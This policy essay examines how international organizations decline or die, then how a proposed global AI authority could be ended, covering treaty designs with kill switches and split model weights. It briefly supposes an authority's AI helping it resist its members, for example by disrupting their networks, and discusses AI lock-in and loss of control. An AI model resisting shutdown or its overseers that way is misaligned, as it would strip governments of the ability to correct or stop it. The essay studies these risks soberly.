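In September the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The larger payment nearly matched its regular bill for the year, about $767 million, but did little to reduce the older debt. At the end of the month the United States still owed $4.26 billion, with $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget. All members together owed more than $6.5 billion in September, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were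 fetching shawls* (2026), and the shortage had already led to cuts in peacekeeping.

Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its debt reaches two years of contributions. The United States is currently billed about $2.1 billion a year for both budgets, which puts the limit at about $4.2 billion, almost exactly what it owes. Experts warned in August that the United States would have to pay more to keep its vote in January 2027, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. Its veto in the Security Council is not at risk.

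The United States is withholding its dues because its support for the UN has fallen. It can afford to pay, and it is leaving or refusing to fund many other parts of the UN. For the other members, the shortage is closer to an outside shock. India's representative said in October that one member owed over 90 percent of the unpaid regular budget, so most of the others pay in the end. They have still accepted cuts rather than cover the American share. Their support may have limits, or they may not want to reward a member for withholding its dues.

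### What governments have decided

Part of the UN's response is UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2025, the organization's eightieth year. Some of the measures are in force and others are only proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025 | Decided, December 2025 |
| Abolition of about 2,900 UN posts | In force since January 2026 |
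| Credits only for unspent money that the UN actually holds | Decided in June 2026 for a four-year trial |
| Peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10 percent lower than the year before | Decided, July 2026 |
| Regular budget for 2027, 1.2 percent lower than in 2026 | Proposed, October 2026 |
| Merger of the UN Development Programme with the UN Office for Project Services | Proposed for study, September 2025 |
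| Merger of the UN Population Fund with UN Women | Proposed for study, September 2025 |
| Closure of UNAIDS by the end of 2026 | Rejected, October 2026 |

The UN's 2026 budget largely follows Guterres's request, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. By October 2026 he put the number of abolished posts at 3,116. He said voluntary departures and reassignments had softened the effect on staff, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He told members that efficiency could not make up for unpaid dues.

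The proposed mergers and closures all involve parts or programmes of the UN, which the main datasets on international organizations leave out. A severe financial crisis could therefore close several large UN offices without changing the mortality figures.

The American exit led the WHO to cut a quarter of its staff, according to the news aggregator Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026). But in May 2025 the WHO's remaining members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20 percent, so they were willing to replace some of the lost money.

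UNAIDS came closer to closing. Guterres had proposed ending it as part of the UN's cost-cutting, and it had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, of whom only 19 work at its headquarters in Geneva. Cullinan (2026) reports in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* that on 26 October 2026 the board rejected the proposal and chose to turn UNAIDS into a smaller "hub". The hub would lead and coordinate the UN's work on HIV, collect data and support community groups. The programme's sponsors, ten UN agencies and the World Bank, would take over most of the technical work.

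UNAIDS had lost more than half its staff by then, but it still had supporters. Its executive director, Winnie Byanyima, thanked the donors, affected countries and activists who had campaigned to keep it. The board has agreed to the change in principle, but a task team still has to produce a budgeted plan. Byanyima's term ends in December, so an interim head will have to manage the change.

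## Whether a change of leaders matters

António Guterres's second term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, and the executive director of UNAIDS will leave the same month. Their successors will each take over an organization that is short of money and halfway through a reorganization. It is hard to say whether a handover at such a time makes an organization more likely to die, partly because "a change of leaders" can mean three different events.

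| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New executive head | One person follows another at the top of the secretariat | Mark Rutte followed Jens Stoltenberg at NATO in 2024 |
| New government in a member state | The secretariat stays the same, but one member may now want something different | The Biden administration rejoined the Paris climate agreement in 2021 |
| Vacancy | A post stays empty because members cannot agree on who should fill it | The World Trade Organization's appeals body has lacked enough judges since December 2019 |

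An executive head has no vote on closing the organization, so a new one can affect its survival only by managing the staff and persuading governments. A new government in a member state can vote on closure and controls that state's dues. Where members fill a post by consensus, one of them can keep it vacant without any collective decision by withholding its agreement, and any work that needs the post-holder stops. Libya did something similar in the Arab Maghreb Union when it refused to take its turn in the presidency.

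### What the mortality studies measured

None of the main statistical studies measures any of these three events.

| Study | Variables closest to leadership |
|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | None (she uses region, mandate, scope, number of members and rules for joining) |
| Debre and Dijkstra | Members' average level of democracy, changes in their GDP, how differently they vote at the UN |
| Gray | Hardship of the headquarters city, autonomy of the secretariat |
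| Haftel and Nadel | Independence of the organization as its founders designed it |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Withdrawal of members |

Debre and Dijkstra come closest, because they discuss politics inside the member states. They cite research that treats political turnover as a threat to public agencies, including a 2002 finding by David Lewis that American agencies are more likely to die when their opponents gain power. But they measure domestic politics only through members' GDP and average level of democracy, which may not change when one elected government replaces another. Their measure of UN voting could reflect a new government's foreign policy, but it describes how much all members differ, so a shift by one state in fifty would barely change it. Their conclusion that domestic factors do not explain the failure of organizations therefore goes further than their evidence supports.

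The data in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) could not capture leadership turnover even indirectly, since most of her variables describe how states designed an organization. Gray is interested in the people who run organizations, but her measures describe a whole secretariat. For example, the hardship premium for Georgetown stays the same when the secretariat there changes leaders.

The statistics are silent on leadership turnover, which is different from showing that it has no effect.

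### A test that could find an effect

To test whether turnover matters, a researcher would need to know who led each organization in each year, why each head left and how long the post stayed empty. The researcher would also need to record every change of government in the member states and each member's share of the dues.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of a change of leaders is that heads often leave because their organization is failing. An able official may resign from a failing organization, or governments may push out someone they blame for its problems. Organizations would then die more often after a handover even if handovers did no harm. Deaths in office largely avoid this problem, since they rarely have much to do with an organization's prospects.

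Heads of international organizations die in office too rarely for their deaths to show whether a change of leader matters. The existing datasets cover roughly 19,000 years of organizational life, counting each organization separately, and about 0.7 percent of organizations die in a given year. If heads serve for five years on average, there were about 3,900 handovers, and some 27 organizations would have died within a year of one by coincidence. If handovers doubled the risk, the number would be 54, and a researcher would easily notice the difference. But if only one head in fifty died in office, there were just 78 such cases, and the expected number of organizational deaths within a year would be about half of one by coincidence and only about one if the risk doubled.

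Researchers could learn more by studying how active organizations are than by studying whether they die. The number of meetings and outputs changes every year, so 78 sudden losses might be enough to show whether an organization does less after its head dies. To study changes in member governments, researchers could compare countries where a party hostile to the organization narrowly won an election with countries where it narrowly lost. The clearest way to study vacancies would be to compare organizations that appoint their head by consensus with ones that can do so by majority vote and whose members are about as divided.

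### Leaders in the causes of death

Dijkstra and Debre list 21 major deaths of international organizations, and none has a change of leader as a recorded cause. The same is true of the 17 left after corrections. But leaders played a part in several of the cases.

The Warsaw Pact and Comecon appear under "decline of the leading state", but a change of member governments was also part of the cause. Soviet decline allowed new governments to take power across Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990, and those governments then voted to end both organizations. The Central American Research Institute for Industry died of mismanagement, so a new head might have helped.

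The Kagera River organization, which ended because of war in Rwanda, is a less clear case. The presidents of two of its four members, Rwanda and Burundi, were killed on 6 April 1994 when their plane was shot down, and the genocide in Rwanda began within hours. But Rwanda's civil war had started in 1990, and the organization did not formally end until 2004.

Dijkstra and Debre looked for the main cause of each death, so a resignation would rarely appear in their list even if it mattered. The list is therefore only weak evidence that a change of leaders has no effect, though it does suggest that historians seldom consider one the main cause of a large organization's death.

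### Avenol and Lester

The League of Nations changed its secretary-general during its worst crisis. Joseph Avenol, a French official, had held the post since 1933. The historian James Barros called him an "unofficial agent in the League" for the great powers. On the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Avenol was planting trees on the lawn of the League's headquarters. He resigned in 1940, and his Irish deputy, Sean Lester, took over. Lester stayed in Geneva because he thought it "essential that some element of the League remained alive" for the post-war world.

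Avenol's resignation cannot have caused the League's death, because most of the great powers had already left. His successor was far more committed to the League but did not save it, because the governments planning the UN did not want his help.

A bolder secretary-general in 1933 might have had more effect than Lester could in 1940, but probably not much more. According to Dijkstra and Debre, the leading members kept important events away from Geneva. Those members would hardly have let another official take charge, and Avenol's passivity may even have suited them.

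Lester probably had more influence on what outlived the League. He kept an office open for six years, so the League could still hand over its buildings and archives in an orderly way in 1946. If he had closed the office in 1940, the UN would have had less to take over.

### George Woods at the World Bank

George Woods, president of the World Bank from 1963 to 1968, is a better example of a new leader who changed an organization's course. Gray describes the Bank of the 1950s as active but stagnant. It approved loans regularly, mostly for infrastructure and energy, and its economists had little say in them. Woods expanded the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries, and made economic research central to lending decisions. New committees connected researchers with loan officers. By the early 1970s the Bank was lending more and publishing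 much more, and Gray classes it as fully alive.

She credits both new leadership and changing global priorities, and the changing priorities probably mattered a good deal. Governments had created the International Development Association in 1960, before Woods arrived. Dozens of newly independent countries were joining the Bank and wanted development loans, so almost any president would have faced pressure to expand. Woods's contribution is easier to see in the research, because a president can decide what the staff work on without a new treaty.

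The World Bank was in no danger of closing when George Woods revived it. It kept growing under Robert McNamara, who succeeded him in 1968, which suggests that the Bank did not depend on Woods. Woods also had members who wanted the Bank to do more, and a head has few ways to revive an organization whose members want little from it.

### NATO under two secretaries-general

The strongest claim that a leader saved an international organization concerns Jens Stoltenberg, a former Norwegian prime minister who led NATO from 2014 to 2024. Leonard Schuette, a political scientist, argued in a 2021 article that NATO would not have survived Donald Trump's first term without Stoltenberg. In a summary for Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, he wrote that Trump was about to announce an American withdrawal at the July 2018 summit. Schuette thought Congress would have prevented a formal exit, but that the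 announcement alone would have done irreparable damage.

*Sweet Nothings* (Schütte, 2026) draws on more than 20 interviews to identify three tactics that Stoltenberg used with Trump. He flattered Trump in public, crediting him with an extra $100 billion in allied defence spending. When Trump threatened at the summit that the United States would go its own way, Stoltenberg used his powers as chairman to call an emergency session on defence spending, which let Trump complain to the other leaders and then claim victory. He also worked with sympathetic American officials, especially Defense Secretary James Mattis, to keep Trump's attention off NATO's Russia policy.

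According to *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2022), the emergency session replaced a planned meeting on Ukraine and Georgia. NATO and American diplomats had pressed the allies to agree on the summit declaration, including its measures on Russia, before Trump arrived. Stoltenberg also helped arrange a new formula for NATO's shared budget under which Germany would pay as much as the United States. The change was largely symbolic, but it let Stoltenberg credit Trump with another success.

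All of these tactics relied on other people's support. Stoltenberg could thank Trump for higher defence spending only because allied governments were spending more, which they had begun to do before Trump took office. Germany had to accept the new formula, and Mattis had to cooperate. Many of the people who told researchers that Stoltenberg mattered worked for NATO or its members, so they had reasons to speak well of him. And Trump may never have intended to leave NATO, since governments rarely carry out threats to leave international organizations.

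Congress is the main rival explanation, though some accounts overstate what it did. Dijkstra and colleagues write that it passed a law in January 2019 against spending federal money on a withdrawal, but only the House of Representatives passed that bill. The Brussels Times' *Can NATO survive Donald Trump?* says Congress ensured in the first term that the president could not leave, but Congress did not legislate against a withdrawal until December 2023. In 2018, Trump faced strong political opposition to a withdrawal but no specific law against one. This makes it more plausible that Stoltenberg mattered, at least on the day of the summit.

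Even if Stoltenberg did save NATO, this would be evidence that a leader's quality matters, not that a change of leaders does. The change was in the government of NATO's most powerful member, the United States, where Trump became president more than two years after Stoltenberg took office.

Mark Rutte took over as head of NATO in October 2024. According to Schütte, the allies chose him because he already got on well with Trump. He took the flattery of Trump further and shortened the 2025 summit to suit him. At the summit, the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related items by 2035. In January 2026 Rutte appeared to help ease a crisis over Trump's threats against Greenland, although Schütte notes that European threats of retaliation may have done more.

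Governments replaced one skilful head with another who used much the same methods, so this handover gives little evidence of what would happen under a weak one. Schütte also thinks that Rutte's success could harm NATO in the long run, because Rutte has dismissed proposals for Europeans to take over more of their own defence, which may leave the alliance badly prepared if American troops withdraw.

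### Comparing several organizations

Dijkstra and colleagues compared NATO with two other bodies that Trump attacked in his first term, the UN climate secretariat and the World Trade Organization (WTO). They used 67 interviews to assess four things that might help officials respond.

| | NATO | UN climate secretariat | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's earlier career | Prime minister | Diplomat | Diplomat |
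| Secretariat | Hierarchical | Built to run conferences, later broadened | Fragmented |
| Formal powers | Strong | Limited | Limited |
| Allies in the United States | Officials and Congress | Cities, states and companies | Few |
| Response to Trump | Active | Indirect, through allies | None with a clear purpose |

NATO, the climate secretariat and the WTO rank in that order both overall and on their responses. Three organizations are too few to separate the effect of leadership from that of the other three factors. Dijkstra and colleagues accept that they have not shown that officials' responses determined what happened to the organizations.

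The climate secretariat is the most useful of the three for studying turnover, because it changed its head a few months before Trump's election. Christiana Figueres, whom the article describes as much more outspoken than her successor, Patricia Espinosa, left in 2016. The table understates Espinosa's standing, since she had been Mexico's foreign minister. In 2017 the American secretary of state refused to meet her. But the secretariat had spent years building ties with cities, companies and universities, and 1,200 of their leaders and other officials joined a movement to keep to the Paris targets. No wave of withdrawals followed the American one. This suggests that an organization can cope with losing a prominent head if it keeps the support that head helped to build.

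Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden. In January 2026, Trump ordered its withdrawal from the underlying climate convention as well.

In their 2025 book, Dijkstra and colleagues extended the comparison to six organizations and more than 100 interviews. They conclude that officials try to fit their response to the threat, and that their ability to do so depends on leadership, the structure of the secretariat and outside networks. *IO survival politics* (2024) gives a name to the most extreme response, in which senior officials believe their organization may die and use extraordinary methods to save it. These studies are good evidence that some heads fight much harder than others, but they can't show how often fighting works, because that would require a count of the heads who, like Lester, fought and lost.

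The second Trump term is a harder test of leaders because more organizations are under attack at once. In *Second Attempt at America First*, Dijkstra (2026) reports that several heads have taken the initiative to protect their organizations, but he gives equal weight to what the other members do. He expects many organizations to shrink and some to merge. A head can influence what gets cut but cannot replace the missing American money without help from other governments.

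### Empty posts at the WTO

Governments can also damage an organization by refusing to appoint anyone. *The Reassertion of National Sovereignty*, an essay on threats to international organizations, lists obstructed appointments alongside budget cuts, rule-breaking and withdrawal. It calls for more systematic research on when such challenges kill an organization.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, is the best-known case. It normally has seven members, who serve four-year terms, and three of them must hear each appeal. The WTO's member governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block every appointment. If the terms are evenly spaced and nobody is replaced, a full Appellate Body will have too few members to hear an appeal in a little under three years.

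The United States had long complained that the judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body exceeded their powers. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment and reappointment. The first seat fell empty in mid-2017, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. Some WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration instead.

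Roberto Azevêdo, the WTO's director-general at the time, stayed out of the dispute over the Appellate Body. His predecessor, Pascal Lamy, had tried to influence the body by moving its staff and limiting the number of assistants. A more active director-general might have found a compromise, but the job gave Azevêdo no power to appoint judges or change how they worked. He also had few allies in Washington, where both parties were critical of the WTO.

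All three kinds of turnover then affected the WTO within a year. Azevêdo left early, in August 2020. The United States blocked Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the candidate most other members wanted, and the top post stayed empty for six months. After Biden became president, his administration dropped the objection, and she took office in March 2021. But the Biden administration kept blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which still had no members in mid-2025.

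The same change of government therefore ended the vacancy for director-general but not those on the Appellate Body. A new government makes a difference where it disagrees with the old one, and the two largely agreed about the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body vacancies also did much more damage, because nobody could stand in for the judges, whereas four deputies kept the secretariat running while the WTO had no director-general.

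The WTO is still alive, so the loss of its Appellate Body would not appear in any count of dead organizations.

### UNASUR's missing secretary-general

The Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) seems to offer stronger evidence that a vacancy can ruin a whole organization. Twelve governments signed its treaty in 2008. Its last secretary-general before the crisis, the former Colombian president Ernesto Samper, left in January 2017. Argentina proposed the diplomat José Octavio Bordón to replace him, but Venezuela objected. Appointments required consensus, so the post stayed empty.

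In April 2018 six members, including Argentina and Brazil, suspended their participation and complained about the deadlock. At least six of the twelve members had withdrawn by March 2020. The exits came after the vacancy, as one would expect if the vacancy caused them.

Some member governments had changed even earlier, however. UNASUR had developed under left-wing presidents. Mauricio Macri took office in Argentina in December 2015 and Michel Temer in Brazil the following year, and both were much more hostile to the Venezuelan government. The dispute over the post was partly a dispute about Venezuela. In March 2019, several of the governments that were leaving UNASUR helped found a new forum, PROSUR, and left Venezuela out. PROSUR had no permanent secretariat, so a working secretariat was probably not all they wanted.

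The vacancy probably sped up the decline. Without a secretary-general, nobody had the authority to prepare meetings or propose a solution, and the empty office gave dissatisfied governments a respectable reason to leave. But the deeper cause was a disagreement among the members, and a later change of governments partly reversed the exits. Brazil and Argentina rejoined in 2023, after voters had put the left back in power, and neither waited for UNASUR to find a new secretary-general.

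### Dictators who die in office

Research on dictatorships suggests what the missing test might find. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Regimes fell much more often when a leader left in another way, such as through a coup. But a coup is often a sign that the regime was already in trouble, so the leader's exit may not be what brought it down. A study of executive heads would face the same problem.

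Their explanation is that the people around a dictator benefit from the regime and have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. International organizations also have such supporters, among their staff and among governments that value the work. If even a dictator's death seldom ends a regime, the departure of an executive head, who has far less power, should seldom end an organization that its members want.

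Dictatorships and international organizations differ in how they fill a vacancy at the top. A dictator's inner circle can choose a successor within days, and those who object risk prison or worse. A member of UNASUR could block every candidate for secretary general for years without losing its membership.

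## How a global AI authority might be ended

No global AI authority exists yet, but several researchers want states to create an international organization with binding power over the development or use of advanced AI. Most proposals aim to prevent a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system far more capable than they are. An organization strong enough to prevent that could also do great harm if the wrong people ran it or its rules were mistaken, so it matters whether its members could end it.

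The history of international organizations suggests that they could. The argument goes like this:

1. International organizations end when their members stop paying, leave, replace them or dissolve them.
2. Members can do this because they keep the money, the staff, the territory and the means of force.
3. A global AI authority would depend on its members in the same way.
4. Its members could therefore end it.

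The claim about how organizations end needs only small corrections. One unhappy member can rarely end an organization. That usually takes a large group of members or the few states that matter most. A replacement can also inherit the old organization's powers.

In nearly every case so far, members have also kept the means to end their organization. Even the Bank for International Settlements and the Danube commission, which earned their own income, depended on powerful governments or central banks.

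The claim that an AI authority would depend on its members in the same way is the argument's weak point, because it is true of some proposals but doubtful for others.

### Three designs

The most detailed plan for an inspectorate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for training with more than 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored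 facility.

The inspectorate would own very little, since firms and governments would keep their chips and models. Only the members of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would fund its regular budget. The Council would appoint a director-general for four years and could recall them at any time. The inspectorate would have no forces of its own, and its members would enforce the rules through sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or bombing data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a milder version, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This version would monitor AI firms and their computing clusters.

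A jointly owned developer would build advanced AI itself. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from the Oxford group Forethought, contains a draft treaty for one. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project, share its profits and hire one or more companies to do the work.

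The plan spreads control of the hardware and the models among the nine founding states. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other eight, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

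A sole controller would go further, because nobody else could build or run comparable AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a similar design in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Forethought's plan comes close. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, though its draft treaty would let them apply for permission to do so. The table shows the strongest form of this design, without Forethought's safeguards.

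| | Inspectorate | Joint developer | Sole controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dues from the leading members | Members' investments, later also sales | Mostly its own sales |
| Computing hardware | Firms and governments | The project, on founders' territory | The authority, on members' territory |
| Models | Firms and governments | The project, with the weights split among founders | The authority |
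| Force | Members | Members | Members, unless its AI provides a substitute |
| Loss of purpose | Could end it | Weak, because profits are a reason to continue | Weak |
| Withdrawal | Could end it if the US or China leaves | Could end it if the US leaves | Weak, because leavers have no comparable AI |
| Replacement | Could end it | Possible while members can get chips | Very difficult |
| Lack of money | Could end it | Could end it early on | Weak |

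The hopeful argument fits an inspectorate well. The United States or China could cut off the inspectorate's funding by refusing to agree on a budget, and it would have no AI models to fall back on.

It is harder to judge whether the joint developer could be ended. In its early years it would need new investment for each larger training run, so members could stop it by declining to pay. It would also need new chips, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold equipment or parts. Both methods would become less effective once the project had a very capable model and enough hardware to run it.

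One member might also capture the joint developer. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for countries that follow the rules, and 23 percent is for sale. Votes follow equity, but companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves this out. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought describes the note as work in progress, but it would matter a great deal in a real treaty.

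If a single authority controlled the only advanced AI, a state that left would give up its share in it. A group of states could not easily build a replacement, because they would start years behind. They could still cut the power to the data centres or send in soldiers. That would work as long as the authority's AI could not help it resist, for example by disrupting the members' computer networks.

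### Exit clauses

Treaties rarely set out how the whole agreement should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending it entirely. Most of their exit provisions cover a single state that wants to leave. Proposals for AI agreements vary more in how they handle termination.

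| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Interim, until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever is sooner | A fixed period |
| Withdrawal | In extraordinary circumstances | No provision | In extraordinary circumstances |
| Notice | 12 months | No provision | 4 months |
| Ending the whole agreement | No provision, but the Executive Council can amend it by consensus | No provision, but a two-thirds vote can amend it | A new organization sets conditions for resuming development |

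MIRI's draft would give states the right to leave, but with severe consequences. During the notice period, a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, the remaining members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the withdrawal article and describes it as a process for leaving in an orderly way.

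These terms would bind small states much more tightly than they would the United States or China, because nobody could make either of those two give up its chips without risking a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so Washington and Beijing could presumably also end the treaty by amendment, whatever the other parties wanted.

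The notice periods differ because they protect different parties. Finke wants members to be able to respond in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice. MIRI's twelve months give the remaining members time to check that a departing member can no longer build dangerous systems.

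Finke mainly recommends a fixed period, during which a new organization works out when AI development would be safe. A deadline makes an ending much more likely, but AI companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final years preparing to rush ahead. Finke notes that some people would also want to keep the limits after the danger had passed. The new organization's staff might be among them if their jobs depended on the limits, so it would be safer to let a separate body judge whether the conditions for safe development had been met.

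Forethought's draft has no withdrawal article, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule, members might have no right to leave. Much would therefore depend on the promised renegotiation. That could come as late as five years after the project had built AGI, when members might have far less leverage over it than at the start.

### Intelsat

Forethought took the deadline and the name of its proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because satellite communication was mainly commercial but also strategically important, as AGI probably would be.

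In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a worldwide system alone, but it chose to involve other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory and influence in the developing world, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly for the telephone company AT&T. A 1962 law created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on the system. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that established Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

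Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1 percent at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent after that. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

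The allies had accepted American dominance on condition that everyone would renegotiate later, and the United States kept its word. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40 percent, ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. This is the best evidence for Forethought's plan, because a dominant state gave up its majority in a strategic technology. But the United States still needed other countries to build or accept ground stations. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies even more for AI, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. That seems right while the project is buying hardware, but less certain once it has an AI system that can design and build more hardware.

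Competition ended Intelsat. National satellite systems took some of its business in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries to keep customers there, and its rules against price discrimination gave poor countries the same low prices. Rich members saw less and less reason to support this, especially after the Cold War, when the United States no longer needed to compete with Moscow for influence. Intelsat, which had 137 members according to Dijkstra and Debre, became a private company in 2001.

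The satellites went to the new company, which was registered in Bermuda, and the telecommunications operators that had represented the members became its shareholders. The United States and the United Kingdom took over the international registration of its orbital positions, so the company still needed licences from governments. The small treaty body that remained was meant to ensure that the company kept serving poorer countries. A group of private equity firms bought the company in 2005, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought it in 2025.

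The members therefore no longer jointly owned the assets, which remained under state control. Most members lost their say, while the few states that issued the licences gained influence.

A privatized AI developer would be harder to control than a privatized satellite operator. A satellite has a known position and a limited set of uses, and nobody can copy it. A company that acquired the weights of an advanced model could run thousands of copies, and anyone who stole the weights could run more. Forethought's draft treaty allows members to transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company by a two-thirds vote, the same majority needed to amend the treaty. If they did so and then closed the organization, it would count as dead even though a private company now owned its most dangerous asset.

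Whether competition would end a joint AI developer depends largely on how AI develops. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes a scenario in which AGI changes little because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. A joint developer would then be in much the same position as Intelsat in the 1990s, and rivals would probably put an end to it. If its lead kept growing, no rivals would appear.

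### What could free an authority from its members

Having its own income would be the mildest change. An authority that sold AI services could earn far more than governments would pay in dues. But its customers, power stations and bank accounts would all be in some country's territory, where the government could tax, block or seize them. The more serious effect may be that member governments receiving a share of the profits would have a reason to keep the authority open even if they disliked what it did.

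Replacing staff with AI would be a bigger change. Members benefit because an organization's employees can resign, refuse an order or talk to a journalist. MIRI's draft relies on this by providing for whistleblower asylum and interviews with researchers. An authority that ran on its own AI would have fewer people who could do these things, and it would be cheaper to run. If AI did most of the work, an organization that now spends 70 percent of its budget on salaries could lose more than half its income and carry on, provided it still had electricity and working chips.

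Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the strongest version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argued that AGI could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals without error and pursue them for millions of years, since digital systems can be copied and checked and need not age. However, the institution would need enough power to defend itself, and in their main scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to provide it. Their argument is compatible with the hopeful one, because members can end an authority while they keep the means of force but may permanently lose that ability if they hand those means over.

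Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists several developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects, including institutions enforced by AGI and the first immortal beings. Forethought's related essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that better forecasting would make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake. Defence might also become permanently easier than attack, in which case nobody could dislodge them.

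The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical when the philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in 2022. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objected that MacAskill himself wanted a central power strong enough to stop cultural change for a while. Hanson also thought that immortality was far from enough to keep values stable or produce a takeover, and that only an AI that improved itself explosively came close. That scenario is easier to imagine now that AI does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. A reader replied that powerful leaders who never died might corrupt the system to stay in office, even without such an AI.

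The record of international organizations partly supports Hanson. No major organization is known to have died mainly because its executive head changed, so keeping the same head forever would remove little of the usual risk of dying. Permanent rulers in the member states would matter more. The Warsaw Pact ended after new governments took office in Eastern Europe, and an authority whose member governments never changed would not end that way.

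The record of past international organizations is a fairly good guide to how an AI inspectorate might end, because it includes nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. For a joint AI developer, there is little precedent beyond Intelsat. The record cannot provide odds for a sole controller with very capable AI, because none of the more than 500 organizations founded since 1815 owned a technology that could do its staff's work or defend it without soldiers, so it would be a mistake to apply the average death rate to one. Members could close the earlier organizations because they held the money, hardware and force, and anyone can check whether a draft treaty would leave all three with them.

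### Dying too soon

For people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, an authority that ends too early is at least as worrying as one that never ends. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. About a fifth of international organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 ended within twenty years. An AI authority might last longer than average if its members were frightened enough, but they would also have to give up far more than members of a typical organization do. The United States ordered its exit from dozens of international bodies in January 2026, so a treaty that one American president signs could easily lose the support of the next.

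Under MIRI's draft, the authority could also become a zombie in several ways. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the post of director-general empty, as members of UNASUR did with their secretary-general. Surprise inspections of suspicious sites need the same consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations. These might detect cheating, but the other country would then have to accept it or use force.

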